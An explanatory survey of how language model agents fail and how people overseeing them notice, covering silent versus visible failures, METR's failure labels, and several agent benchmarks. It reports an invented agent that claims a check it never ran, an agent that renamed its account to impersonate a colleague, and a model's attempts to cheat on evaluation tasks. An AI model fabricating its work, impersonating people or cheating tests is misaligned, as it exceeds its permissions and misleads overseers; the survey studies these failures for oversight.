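# How language model agents fail, and how people overseeing them notice

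## Agents, their transcripts and the people who check them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language model agent uses such a model to do a task in many steps. The model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, another program carries it out, and the model receives the result before picking the next action. People use agents to write software, search the web, handle customer requests and analyse data.

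Some agent failures are much easier to notice than others. Anybody can see that something went wrong when an agent stops with an error message, but somebody has to check a tidy answer to find out that it is wrong. The practical question for people who rely on agents is whether the remaining failures become harder to notice as agents improve. Answering it takes some knowledge of how an agent works, what record it leaves, and what a person can learn from that record.

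### The loop and how it ends

The model by itself can only produce text. An "action" is text in an agreed format that the program around the model recognises and executes. This program, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), also supplies the tools, passes results back to the model and controls when the run stops.

The *agents api* page in the documentation for Inspect, the model-testing software built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows a short version of the loop. The scaffold sends the model the whole conversation and a list of tools, then adds the model's reply to the conversation. If the reply contains tool calls, the scaffold runs them, adds their results to the conversation and repeats the process. Otherwise, the loop ends and the last reply is the agent's answer.

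A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its transcript, also called a trajectory or trace, is the full record of the run, including every message, action and result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

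Most runs end when the agent submits an answer, and others end when they hit a limit. The Inspect loop has a maximum number of messages because a model that kept calling tools would otherwise never stop. Time limits can also end a run. The example in UK AISI's *setting limits* allows ten minutes of working time, with thirty minutes of clock time as a backstop because the software can undercount working time.

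A run can also end in a crash, and then the last message may not come from the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinator, and in 25 of those the scaffold then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

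### One task, four failed runs

Suppose the treasurer of a small club asks an agent to add up this year's membership payments from a file called payments.csv. The file lists 48 payments of £30 each, so the right total is £1,440. The amount is entered as "30" in 46 rows and as "£30" in the other two. A script that expects a bare number may fail to read those two. Here are four invented examples of how the run could go wrong.

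- **Repeated failed actions.** The agent misspells the file name and gets the error "file not found". It issues the same command again, gets the same error, and carries on like this until the message limit ends the run.
- **Giving up early.** The agent misspells the file name once and stops: "I could not open the file. It may be damaged. Please upload it again."
- **Unverified final answer.** The agent opens the file, writes a script that skips any amount it cannot interpret as a number, and submits "Total membership payments: £1,380". It never counts how many rows went into the sum.
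- **Fabricated report.** The agent does exactly the same work, but its final message is longer: "Total membership payments: £1,380. I compared the number of payments added with the number of rows in the file, and all 48 are in the sum." It made no such comparison.

What a person learns depends on where the person looks.

| Run | Someone who reads only the final message sees | Someone who reads the transcript sees | Someone who recomputes the total finds |
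|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the failing command | No total, perhaps a notice about the limit | The same command and the same error, over and over | £1,440, with nothing to compare it to |
| Gives up early | No total, and an excuse that may sound reasonable | One misspelt name and no second attempt | £1,440, and a file that opens normally |
| Submits an unchecked total | A plausible figure | A script that skips some amounts, and no row count | A gap of £60, without its cause |
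| Reports a check it never ran | A plausible figure and a reassurance | The same script, and no comparison anywhere | A gap of £60, and a reason to doubt the reassurance |

The run with the invented check is arguably the worst of the four, and its final message is the most reassuring. A reader can detect the invention from the transcript only by noticing that the command for the check is missing, which is harder to spot than an error that appears thirty times. Someone who recomputes the total will find both wrong figures without reading any transcript.

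Recomputing doesn't expose an invented check when the total is right, though. If the two currency signs were not in the file, the script would get the sum right, but the agent could still report the comparison it never made. The treasurer would recompute the total, get £1,440, and be satisfied. She would not learn about the agent's habit of inventing checks, which may matter a great deal next time.

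The two runs that produce no total are visible failures, which show up as an error, a failed test or a run that never finishes. The two that produce £1,380 are silent failures, wrong results that pass the checks in place and look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used this contrast to design a laboratory study of people overseeing a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was wrong and the supplied checks failed, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In others the code was also wrong but the checks passed, and participants could find the defect only by inspecting the code, reasoning about the requirements or writing a targeted test.

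Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the checks as well as on the mistake. If the scaffold automatically compared row counts, the £1,380 run would end with a warning, and the same mistake would be a visible failure.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for most of these problems long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that researchers now apply to agents. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

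In the club's case, the fault is the line of the script that drops amounts it cannot interpret. The error is a running sum that is £60 short. The failure happens when the treasurer receives £1,380. An error does not always cause a failure. If the agent had counted the rows before submitting, found 46 instead of 48 and fixed the script, the sum would have been wrong for only a few steps and harmed nobody.

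The word "adjudged" also matters, because naming the fault takes judgement. One could blame the script, whoever typed the currency signs, or the treasurer for not mentioning that the file was messy. Avižienis and colleagues allow for faults in the instructions, so a system can meet its specification and still produce a result its user finds unacceptable. If the treasurer wanted late payments left out but never said so, a correct sum of the file would be a failure of that sort.

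They also distinguish latent errors, which are present but undetected, from detected ones, and unsignalled failures from signalled ones, where a warning reaches the user. Unsignalled and signalled failures correspond closely to silent and visible failures. However, they use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers nothing at all, so a run that loops to its limit without producing output would count as one. Dissanayake and colleagues use "silent" for nearly the opposite case, a complete and plausible output that contains a defect.

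Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from public collections. Of these, 72 ended in a wrong output and 23 ended with no answer to the task. This suggests that failed runs often end in something that at least has the form of an answer, but the result should not be generalized far. A language model did the annotating, with no measure of agreement between human annotators, and most of the tasks were questions with short answers. Not every wrong output is a silent failure either, since some would look odd to anyone who glanced at them.

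### Three ways to oversee an agent

An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's failures, during the run or afterwards. The overseer can approve actions as they happen, read the transcript, or test the result.

Under an approval policy, a person, or a rule that a person wrote, checks an agent's action before it takes effect. UK AISI's *inspect ai.agent* documents Inspect's approval policies for tool calls and its review policies for what the calls return. A person can also intervene in a run without approving every action. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes controls that let someone watching a live run interrupt the agent, cancel a tool call, send a message that reaches the agent at the start of its next turn, or cancel the run and decide whether to score it or treat it as an error.

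The main advantage of requiring approval is that a person can stop an agent's action before it happens. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person who had to approve the renaming could have refused it, whereas someone who tested the result would have learned only that the code had not arrived.

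But people approving an action mostly judge whether it is acceptable, and a harmless action can still produce a wrong answer. The treasurer would reasonably approve a request to run the script that adds up the payments, even in the run that ends £60 short. People can also approve actions without evaluating them. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described continuing to prompt and approve without thinking much about the content.

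Reading the transcript is the most direct way to find out what the agent did and what it left undone, but transcripts can be very long. Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters from their study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". In everyday use, people often see only a trace display, the interface's version of the transcript, which may shorten or summarise it and leave out important lines.

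Testing the result does not rely on the agent's account of its own work, but a complete test takes as much effort as doing the task. A treasurer who adds up every payment herself has no use for the agent. She needs quicker diagnostic evidence, meaning an observation that would come out differently if the suspected error were present. For example, she can count the rows in the sum, which will number 46 if the script dropped two payments and 48 if it did not. Running the script a second time returns £1,380 again, but this is not diagnostic because the script would repeat a correct total too.

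Some work can't be checked by recomputing a total. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether research is comprehensive, and that the right standard for a market survey differs from the one for a scientific report. An overseer can still check whether the sources support the claims, but that tests only parts of the result.

### Noticing, locating and correcting

Suppose the treasurer compares £1,380 with the bank statement and sees that £60 is missing. She has noticed a failure but has not corrected it or found its cause, which could be in the script, the file or the bank's records.

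She can complete one of these steps without completing the others. If she corrects the figure by adding up the payments by hand, without locating the cause, the same script will drop the same sort of entry next year. She can also locate the cause and tell the agent to handle currency signs, but get back a script that handles them in one place and not in another.

Agents also often miss their own mistakes, or notice them without fixing them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop software features over successive stages, the agents failed to notice their earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. An agent, a tool or an automatic verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically the agent changed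 its next action but not the underlying belief, so the same loop came back in a different form.

That zero looks worse than it is because the collection holds only failed runs. A run in which the agent noticed an error, fixed it and succeeded would not appear in it. The finding therefore describes what went wrong where correction failed, and it cannot be used as a rate of successful correction. Neither study included a human overseer.

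Repairing an agent also leaves some of its effects in place. Restarting the chat agent from an earlier point would have cleared its false belief that it had asked Alex Turner, but the account would have kept its new name until somebody changed it back.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the main result reported is usually the share of runs that succeed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had each agent attempt each task about eight times and scored each attempt as a success or failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set a success threshold to represent human performance.

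All four failed runs would score zero on the club's task. An agent that succeeds half the time and otherwise loops until it hits the limit would score 50%, and so would one that succeeds half the time and otherwise invents its checks. The treasurer could use the looping agent quite safely, because she would know when it had failed, but she would have to check every figure from the other agent herself before relying on it. A run with the right total and an invented check would also count as a full success.

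A benchmark score can misstate how often an agent succeeds. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the benchmark repaired and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Much of the agent's apparent failure came from the test and the scaffold, and Anthropic's rule is not to trust a score until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

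If the grading is sound, a rising score means that failures have become rarer, but it doesn't show what the remaining failures look like. To find that out, Kwa and colleagues had to go back to the transcripts of a weaker and a stronger model, and they found that the two failed in very different ways.

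## A weaker and a stronger model compared by hand

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published their comparison in March 2025. The weaker model was GPT-4 1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the stronger was o1, released in December 2024. METR randomly sampled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106 and 32 by o1, and labelled each run by hand with one reason for its failure.

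Both models are now old. METR rates an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 1106 had a horizon of about 8.5 minutes and o1 had one of about 39 minutes. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and lowered the GPT-4 figure to 3.6 minutes.

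By early 2026 the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. In May METR warned on its page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and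 more open-ended tasks and found models weaker where the work needs judgement. The 63 labelled runs come from an earlier period, when even the stronger agent failed at most tasks that take an expert more than an hour.

### Four labels for 63 runs

Kwa and colleagues used four categories and an "other" row. A run could have only one label.

| Reason for failure | What the agent did | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
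|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made a plan that could not work, or chose tools that could not carry it out | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | Made a mistake of calculation or logic at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment | Stopped partway and submitted a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated failed actions | Kept doing what had not worked, such as rerunning a command that gave an error, and tried nothing else | 12 | 2 |
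| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

Repeated failed actions made up more than a third of GPT-4's failures and a sixteenth of o1's. Premature abandonment made up about a quarter of GPT-4's failures and half of o1's. The shares of the other failure types hardly differ.

The counts support a move away from loops, which anybody can spot, much better than they support a move towards unchecked answers, which look finished. This is because premature abandonment covers two behaviours that would look very different to an overseer. The label would probably apply both to the treasurer's agent that gave up after one misspelt file name, which she would notice at once, and to the one that submitted £1,380 without counting the rows. The table would be the same whether all 16 of o1's abandoned runs ended in nonsense that no user would accept or in plausible wrong answers.

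Some unverified final answers may also be counted under other labels, because each run gets only one label even if the agent makes a reasoning mistake and then submits without checking. The £1,380 run could go under reasoning because the script skips amounts with a currency sign, or under abandonment because nobody counted the rows. Later work has tried other schemes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels each mistake in a run separately. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, separates runs that stop just short of success from runs that give up with less done, but it does this by score, so it doesn't isolate unchecked answers either.

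### What the transcripts looked like

METR also had contractors read every run by every model on selected groups of tasks. It chose tasks on which newer models did much better than older ones, so the examples show what improvement looked like but can't be used to estimate how common it was. Most of the examples also involve models other than the two in the table.

One task was to debug a small amount of Python. GPT-4 Turbo caused a syntax error by putting a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet first added code in the wrong place, then tried several times to repair the file with a command-line editing tool, which led to indentation errors and duplicated methods. Eventually it stopped using the tool and successfully rewrote the whole file.

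For the first several steps, these two runs would have looked much the same to a person watching live, with each agent failing to fix its own edit. Only the change of approach distinguishes them. The labels can also be imprecise: either one is defensible for the GPT-4 Turbo run, because the agent kept failing at the same repair and then abandoned the task.

Other improvements were more basic. GPT-3 often could not write a command in the format the scaffold required, even after a reminder. GPT-4o could, but it sometimes wrote a script by sending each line as a separate command. o1-preview, an early version of o1, edited files on the same task without difficulty.

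Most of the errors in the table are easy to see, but newer models also avoided some that nobody would have seen. One data task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed in 1972. Code with this mistake normally runs without an error message and returns a believable height, so the wrong answer could easily have gone unnoticed. o1-preview read the question correctly and included every building completed up to that year.

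Kwa and colleagues found that all the models still had trouble judging their own solutions when there was no easy way to check them. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function that it had to probe sparingly. The researchers also rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", one of which was the lack of a way to check an answer during the run. Each additional kind was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. That estimate pools all 16 kinds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of missing checks.

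The models also tended to attempt things without first checking how to do them, and looked for information only after failing. In one task, the instructions pointed to a local file documenting a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the interface's addresses first and opened the file when they got an error. In another, agents had to read a file in an unknown encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

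Guessing first does little harm when a wrong guess produces an error message, but much more when nothing shows that the guess was wrong. One of METR's tasks was to find how many tasks the best-performing agent had completed "according to the AR report". o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and then guessed. The right answer was four, but someone who read only o1's answer could not have told that a guess of three or five was wrong.

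METR made a version of this task with meaningless file names and no mention of the report's name in the question. o1 then searched more generally and its success rate rose from 34% to 50%, while the time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes. This is a clear case of o1 submitting unverified final answers, but it comes from a separate experiment on a single task and doesn't show how many of the 16 abandoned runs ended this way.

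### Chance and the labellers

With only about thirty runs per model, luck could produce fairly large differences. Fisher's exact test measures how likely that is. Of the 63 runs, 14 have the label "repeated failed actions", 12 from one model and 2 from the other. Suppose the label had nothing to do with the model, and the 63 runs were divided at random into groups of 31 and 32. The test adds up the probabilities of every split of the 14 that is no more likely than 12 and 2. The total is about 0.002, so chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about twice in a thousand random divisions.

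The same calculation for premature abandonment, 8 against 16, gives about 0.07. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as established only if this figure is below 0.05, and that threshold is too lenient here because these two rows stand out only after one has seen the table. A simple correction is to multiply each figure by five, the number of rows one could have picked. This gives about 0.01 for repeated actions, which is still below the threshold, and about 0.35 for abandonment, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

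Both calculations rely on the labels being correct. Kwa and colleagues do not report how often two readers gave the same run the same label, and the backslash example suggests that readers could easily differ. In the same paper, they did measure consistency among people scoring code changes. Contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers who knew the code. Those figures do not carry over to labelling failures, which is a different kind of judgement, but they are a reason to want agreement figures for the labels too.

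The fall in repeated actions is fairly robust to disputed labels. A second reader would have to move five of GPT-4's twelve looping runs to other categories before the uncorrected p-value rose above 0.05. Whether the difference in abandonment looks significant could depend on how one reader labels one transcript, because one more o1 run labelled as abandonment would lower the uncorrected p-value to about 0.04.

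The test also treats the runs as independent. The sample may include repeated attempts at one task, and runs on the same or similar tasks tend to go wrong in similar ways. If several sampled runs came from one group of related tasks, the real uncertainty is larger than calculated here.

### Harder tasks and a different scaffold

Even if the difference in repeated actions is real, the model may not have caused it, because METR changed two other things along with the model.

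Both models attempted the same tasks, but o1 succeeded at more of them, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest this and the peculiarities of o1 as possible reasons for its higher share of abandonment. Harder tasks involve more reading before answering and often give less feedback. GPT-4 might have abandoned the harder tasks just as often. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models failed, but the published counts do not break the failures down by task.

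The way METR built its tasks may matter as well. Very few of them penalize a single mistake, so an agent can usually undo what it did and try again. The main exception is submitting an answer too early, which ends the run. An agent that gets better at recovering from errors will lose fewer runs to most kinds of mistake, but it still can't undo an early submission. One would therefore expect early submissions to make up a growing share of failures even if the agent's habits at the end of a run never changed.

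The other change was the scaffold. GPT-4 ran in a simple scaffold, modular-public, where the model proposes one command per step. o1 ran in Triframe, where at each step the model writes a plan, proposes three actions based on the plan and three not based on it, and scores all six twice from −2 to 2. Triframe then executes the action with the highest average score.

Kwa and colleagues call this "slightly different", but it could plausibly reduce repetition by itself. Suppose a model proposes the same failed command 60% of the time after an error. In the simple scaffold, it would repeat the command 60% of the time. With six independent proposals, all six would be repeats only about 5% of the time, and otherwise there would be at least one alternative to choose. Real proposals are not independent, because the same model generates them in response to the same error, and it might score the repeat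 highest anyway. The true effect is surely smaller than in this example, but nobody has measured it for these runs.

Triframe might also encourage early submission. If a model proposes submitting its answer 10% of the time, six independent proposals will include at least one submission 47% of the time. That submission would still need the highest score to be chosen.

METR gave o1 a different scaffold because the model seemed to struggle with using tools, "responding to environmental feedback", and acting as an agent in general. This makes the problem worse, because responding poorly to feedback is very close to what "repeated failed actions" describes. METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance out of o1, but made at most minor adjustments for GPT-4. The table therefore compares a model that had special help with this weakness to one that had almost none.

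When METR moved its tests to new software in 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and the new setup. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old setup, which METR took as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. METR compared only success rates, not types of failure.

The Python example is better evidence that the models themselves improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same simple scaffold as GPT-4, without six proposals to choose from, and it still abandoned the tool that was not working. Based on the contractors' readings, METR dated the improvement in recovery from GPT-4o onwards, and GPT-4o used the simple scaffold too. These are impressions without counts, but Triframe cannot explain them. Newer models probably did repeat themselves less, but the drop from 12 to 2 probably overstates how much of this was due to the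 model.

### Shares of failures and failures per run

Even with perfect labels and identical scaffolds, the table would also be limited because it gives each type of failure as a share of all failures, and that share can rise while that type of failure becomes rarer.

In an example with invented success rates, an older agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and a newer agent in 70. Wrong answers that the agent never checked make up a quarter of the older agent's 80 failures and half of the newer agent's 30.

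| Per 100 runs (invented) | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 70 |
| Unchecked wrong answers | 20 | 15 |
| Other failures, all obvious | 60 | 15 |
| Unchecked wrong answers as a share of failures | 25% | 50% |

The older agent fails on 80% of tasks and the newer one on 30%, but the share of failures that are unchecked wrong answers has doubled, from 25% to 50%. A user who gives each agent 100 tasks will therefore receive 20 unchecked wrong answers from the older agent and 15 from the newer one. The number per 100 tasks is the failure rate multiplied by the share, so when the share doubles, the number still falls if the failure rate drops by more than half.

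The user also has more reason to trust the newer agent's results when they look finished, even though a larger share of its failures are hard to see. If all the other failures are obvious, the older agent delivers 40 results that look finished, and half of them are wrong. The newer one delivers 85, of which 15, or about 18%, are wrong.

One can try the same conversion on METR's own figures. On HCAST, the collection of 97 tasks that made up most of its longer work, GPT-4 1106 succeeded 30% of the time and o1 54%. Assuming the labelled failures are typical of failures on HCAST, the numbers per 100 runs are roughly as follows.

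| Estimated failures per 100 HCAST runs | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 27 | 3 |
| Premature abandonment | 18 | 23 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 14 | 10 |
| Poor planning or tool choice | 9 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |
| All failures | 70 | 46 |

Unlike the original counts, these estimates cover the same tasks for both models, so the harder tasks behind o1's failures no longer distort the comparison in the same way. Reasoning failures are somewhat rarer with o1, although they make up a slightly larger share of its failures. That fits the contractors' impression that newer models reason better, which the original table seems to contradict.

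With the real success rates, unlike the invented ones, the estimate for abandonment rises, from 18 to 23 per 100 runs. Abandonment's share of failures doubled, while the failure rate fell by only about a third. I would not make much of the increase, because the samples are small and the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 for GPT-4 and about 15 to 30 for o1. The drop in repeated actions matches almost the entire drop in failures, which was 24 per 100 runs.

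Even a real increase would not mean that o1 was more careless about checking. A run that loops until it hits a limit never submits an answer. If GPT-4 had escaped some of its loops, it might have submitted unchecked answers in those runs too. To compare the two models' habits, one would have to count how often each checked its answer before submitting, across all the runs in which it submitted one. METR did not label the successful runs, but the count would have to include them, because an agent that correctly guesses "four" without finding the report gets full marks.

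## Comparisons across many models

METR compared only two models, each in its own scaffold. Several later studies ran more models on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Some also recorded separately whether an agent ran out of steps, gave up or answered wrongly.

### Running out of steps and finishing wrong

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as recording a short delivery in a pharmacy's stock ledger. Each model tried each task once, with a limit of 30 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs. A run succeeded only if the requested result was right and every unrelated file stayed unchanged.

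They sorted the failed runs into five classes, based on each run's final state and execution record: wrong output, an unwanted change to another file, hitting the step limit, a "malformed loop" or an execution error. Wrong output was the most common failure for the stronger models. The smallest models most often hit the step limit, which accounted for 43% of failures for the weakest, EuroLLM-9B.

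The shift in shares therefore appears here too. Ranaldi and colleagues also report how often each agent declared its task finished, which allows a rough count of silent failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the task finished in 88% of runs but succeeded in only 49%, so it declared a failed task finished in at least 39 of every 100 runs. The count could be as high as 51 if it did so in every failed run.

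| Model | Succeeded | Declared finished | Hit the limit | Finished but wrong, per 100 runs | Wrong, as a share of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 88% | 10% | 39–51 | 44–58% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 82% | 17% | 33–51 | 40–62% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 79% | 17% | 40–61 | 51–78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 58% | 34% | 34–58 | 58–100% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 11% | 35% | 58% | 24–35 | 69–100% |

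Given 100 of these tasks, the strongest agent would return more wrong results marked as finished than the weakest agent, which usually didn't finish. But each finished result from the strongest agent was more likely to be right.

Some of these failures would be very hard to see. An agent working for a secretary in Bologna had to mark a case as expired in the current deadline register. It first marked the case in an outdated copy, then found the current register and marked it there too. The secretary would find the entry she had asked for, and only a comparison with the original files would reveal the stray edit. Depending on the model, 10 to 17 of every 100 runs met all the requirements of the task but failed because of a change like this.

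The published success rates may come from a fitted line rather than raw results. For eight of the nine models, the rate falls by the same amount with each extra step in the reference solution, and raw rates are rarely that regular. GPT-5's rate, for instance, goes from 59.5% to 51.5%, 43.5% and 35.5%.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on investigating 25 security incidents, using 229 questions about evidence such as network recordings and memory dumps. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: the agent uses up its rounds, gives up, or answers wrongly. All three are largely visible at the end of a run, and the paper reports each as a percentage of all questions. The figures here cover eight of the 11 models.

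| Model | Used up its rounds | Gave up | Answered wrongly | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 23.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.1% | 9.2% | 40.2% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7% | 11.4% | 42.6% | 76.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.4% | 0.9% | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
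| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.2% | 1.6% | 11.5% | 18.3% |

The three Llama models often got stuck repeating the same or very similar commands, and the other eight rarely did. Wrong answers are more common for the middling models than for either the weakest or the strongest. Wrong answers make up about three quarters of GPT-5's failures and only a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's, but GPT-5 still gives fewer of them because it fails much less often. On the office tasks, wrong answers did not become less common among the strongest models, and even the best agents failed about half the time.

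The table also separates two behaviours that METR grouped together as "premature abandonment". GPT-4o gave up on a quarter of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts, while GPT-5 almost never gave up. This study did not include o1, the stronger model METR tested, but o3-mini, a smaller model from the same series, answered 58.1% of questions wrongly and gave up on 0.9%. This makes it somewhat more plausible that many of o1's abandoned runs ended in an unchecked answer, although the tasks are very different.

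Stronger models can also use up their rounds. This almost never happened to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it accounts for a fifth of GPT-5's failures and more than a quarter of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Jajodia and colleagues observe that these newer models keep trying other strategies where older ones quit. An agent that hits the limit may therefore be stuck or still trying new things.

### Fourteen failure modes and a judge

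The classes so far mostly describe how a run ended, while MAST, a taxonomy that several later papers use, describes what went wrong during the run. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from transcripts of multi-agent systems running on models such as GPT-4o.

The annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five systems without starting from fixed categories. They named each problem they found, compared it with the problems they had already named, and stopped when further reading turned up nothing new. Three annotators then independently labelled five transcripts using the resulting list. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

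The readers rewrote, split, merged and deleted categories until they agreed on those five transcripts, then tested the new list on five others. Kappa was 0.92 on that set, 0.84 on a third, and 0.79 on two systems that they had not used to develop the list. Before these revisions, experienced readers barely agreed even with a shared list of labels, which is a reason for caution about studies that skip this step.

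The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups, and one run can show several.

- **Specification issues** include repeating steps, losing track of earlier conversation and not recognising that the task is complete.
- **Misalignment between agents** includes acting on an assumption instead of asking, drifting off the task, and doing something other than what the agent's own reasoning called for.
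- **Task verification** covers stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking incorrectly.

Step repetition was the most common failure mode, at 17% of all labels. The two modes for poor checking together made up 13%. That probably understates how often agents failed to check, because MAST classifies each failure by its origin. For example, if a script drops two payments and nobody counts the rows, the label goes to the error in the script rather than the missing check.

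Most of those labels come from an LLM judge. Cemri and colleagues gave o1 the definitions and some examples, and tested it on the third set of five transcripts. It agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, kappa was 0.58. The 94% is inflated because most modes are absent from most transcripts, and every correct "no" counts as agreement. The judge missed 23% of the failure modes that people had found, and the test covered only five transcripts. *MAESTRO* (2026), another study of multi-agent systems, gave several judge models the same final responses and correct answers, and found that they could disagree on the detailed cause of failure.

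### MAST on three models

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, where agents diagnose outages in cloud software. They do not say whether people or a judge did the labelling. Gemini 3 Flash made 100 of the runs, with an average recall (roughly the share of the true causes that the agent found) of 75.5%. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B made 105 runs each, and their average recall was 28.6% and 12.4%.

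Failed runs by Gemini showed 2.6 failure modes on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi and 5.3 for GPT-OSS. Transcript length probably doesn't explain this difference, even though longer transcripts offer more room for mistakes. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) ran the same three models on ITBench, Gemini took in about 5.4 million tokens (fragments of words) per run, while GPT-OSS took in 230,000. Sebin and colleagues conclude that failures with fewer simultaneous problems are easier to diagnose. That is reasonable for an engineer who already knows the run failed, but an overseer who doesn't know has fewer signs to notice.

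Step repetition did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Kimi repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, and Gemini repeated steps less when it failed than when it succeeded. Someone diagnosing an outage may well check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. An overseer who flagged every repeated command would raise many false alarms on this kind of work.

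Incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. Sebin and colleagues report that it showed a "52 percent increase" in Gemini's failed runs over its successful ones, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points. Stopping too early and not recognising when to stop were both much more common in Kimi's failed runs than in its successful ones. GPT-OSS lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, while Gemini never did.

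Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but elsewhere they list it among the flaws from which a run can recover. The finding may also be partly circular, because if an agent approves its own answer and the answer is wrong, the check was incorrect almost by definition. A labeller who knows the outcome would find incorrect verification far more readily in failed runs than in successful ones, even if the agent checked just as carelessly in both.

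### Which categories match

| What happened | METR | WorldBench | Security incidents | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used up its steps | No label | Iteration-cap hit | Round exceed | No label |
| Kept repeating itself | Repeated failed actions | No separate label | Infinite loop, as a cause | Step repetition |
| Quit early | Premature abandonment | No separate label | Give up | Premature termination |
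| Handed in something wrong | No separate label | Wrong output | Wrong answer | No separate label |
| Checked badly or not at all | Part of premature abandonment | No label | No label | Incomplete or incorrect verification |
| Changed something unrelated | No label | Collateral edit | No label | No label |

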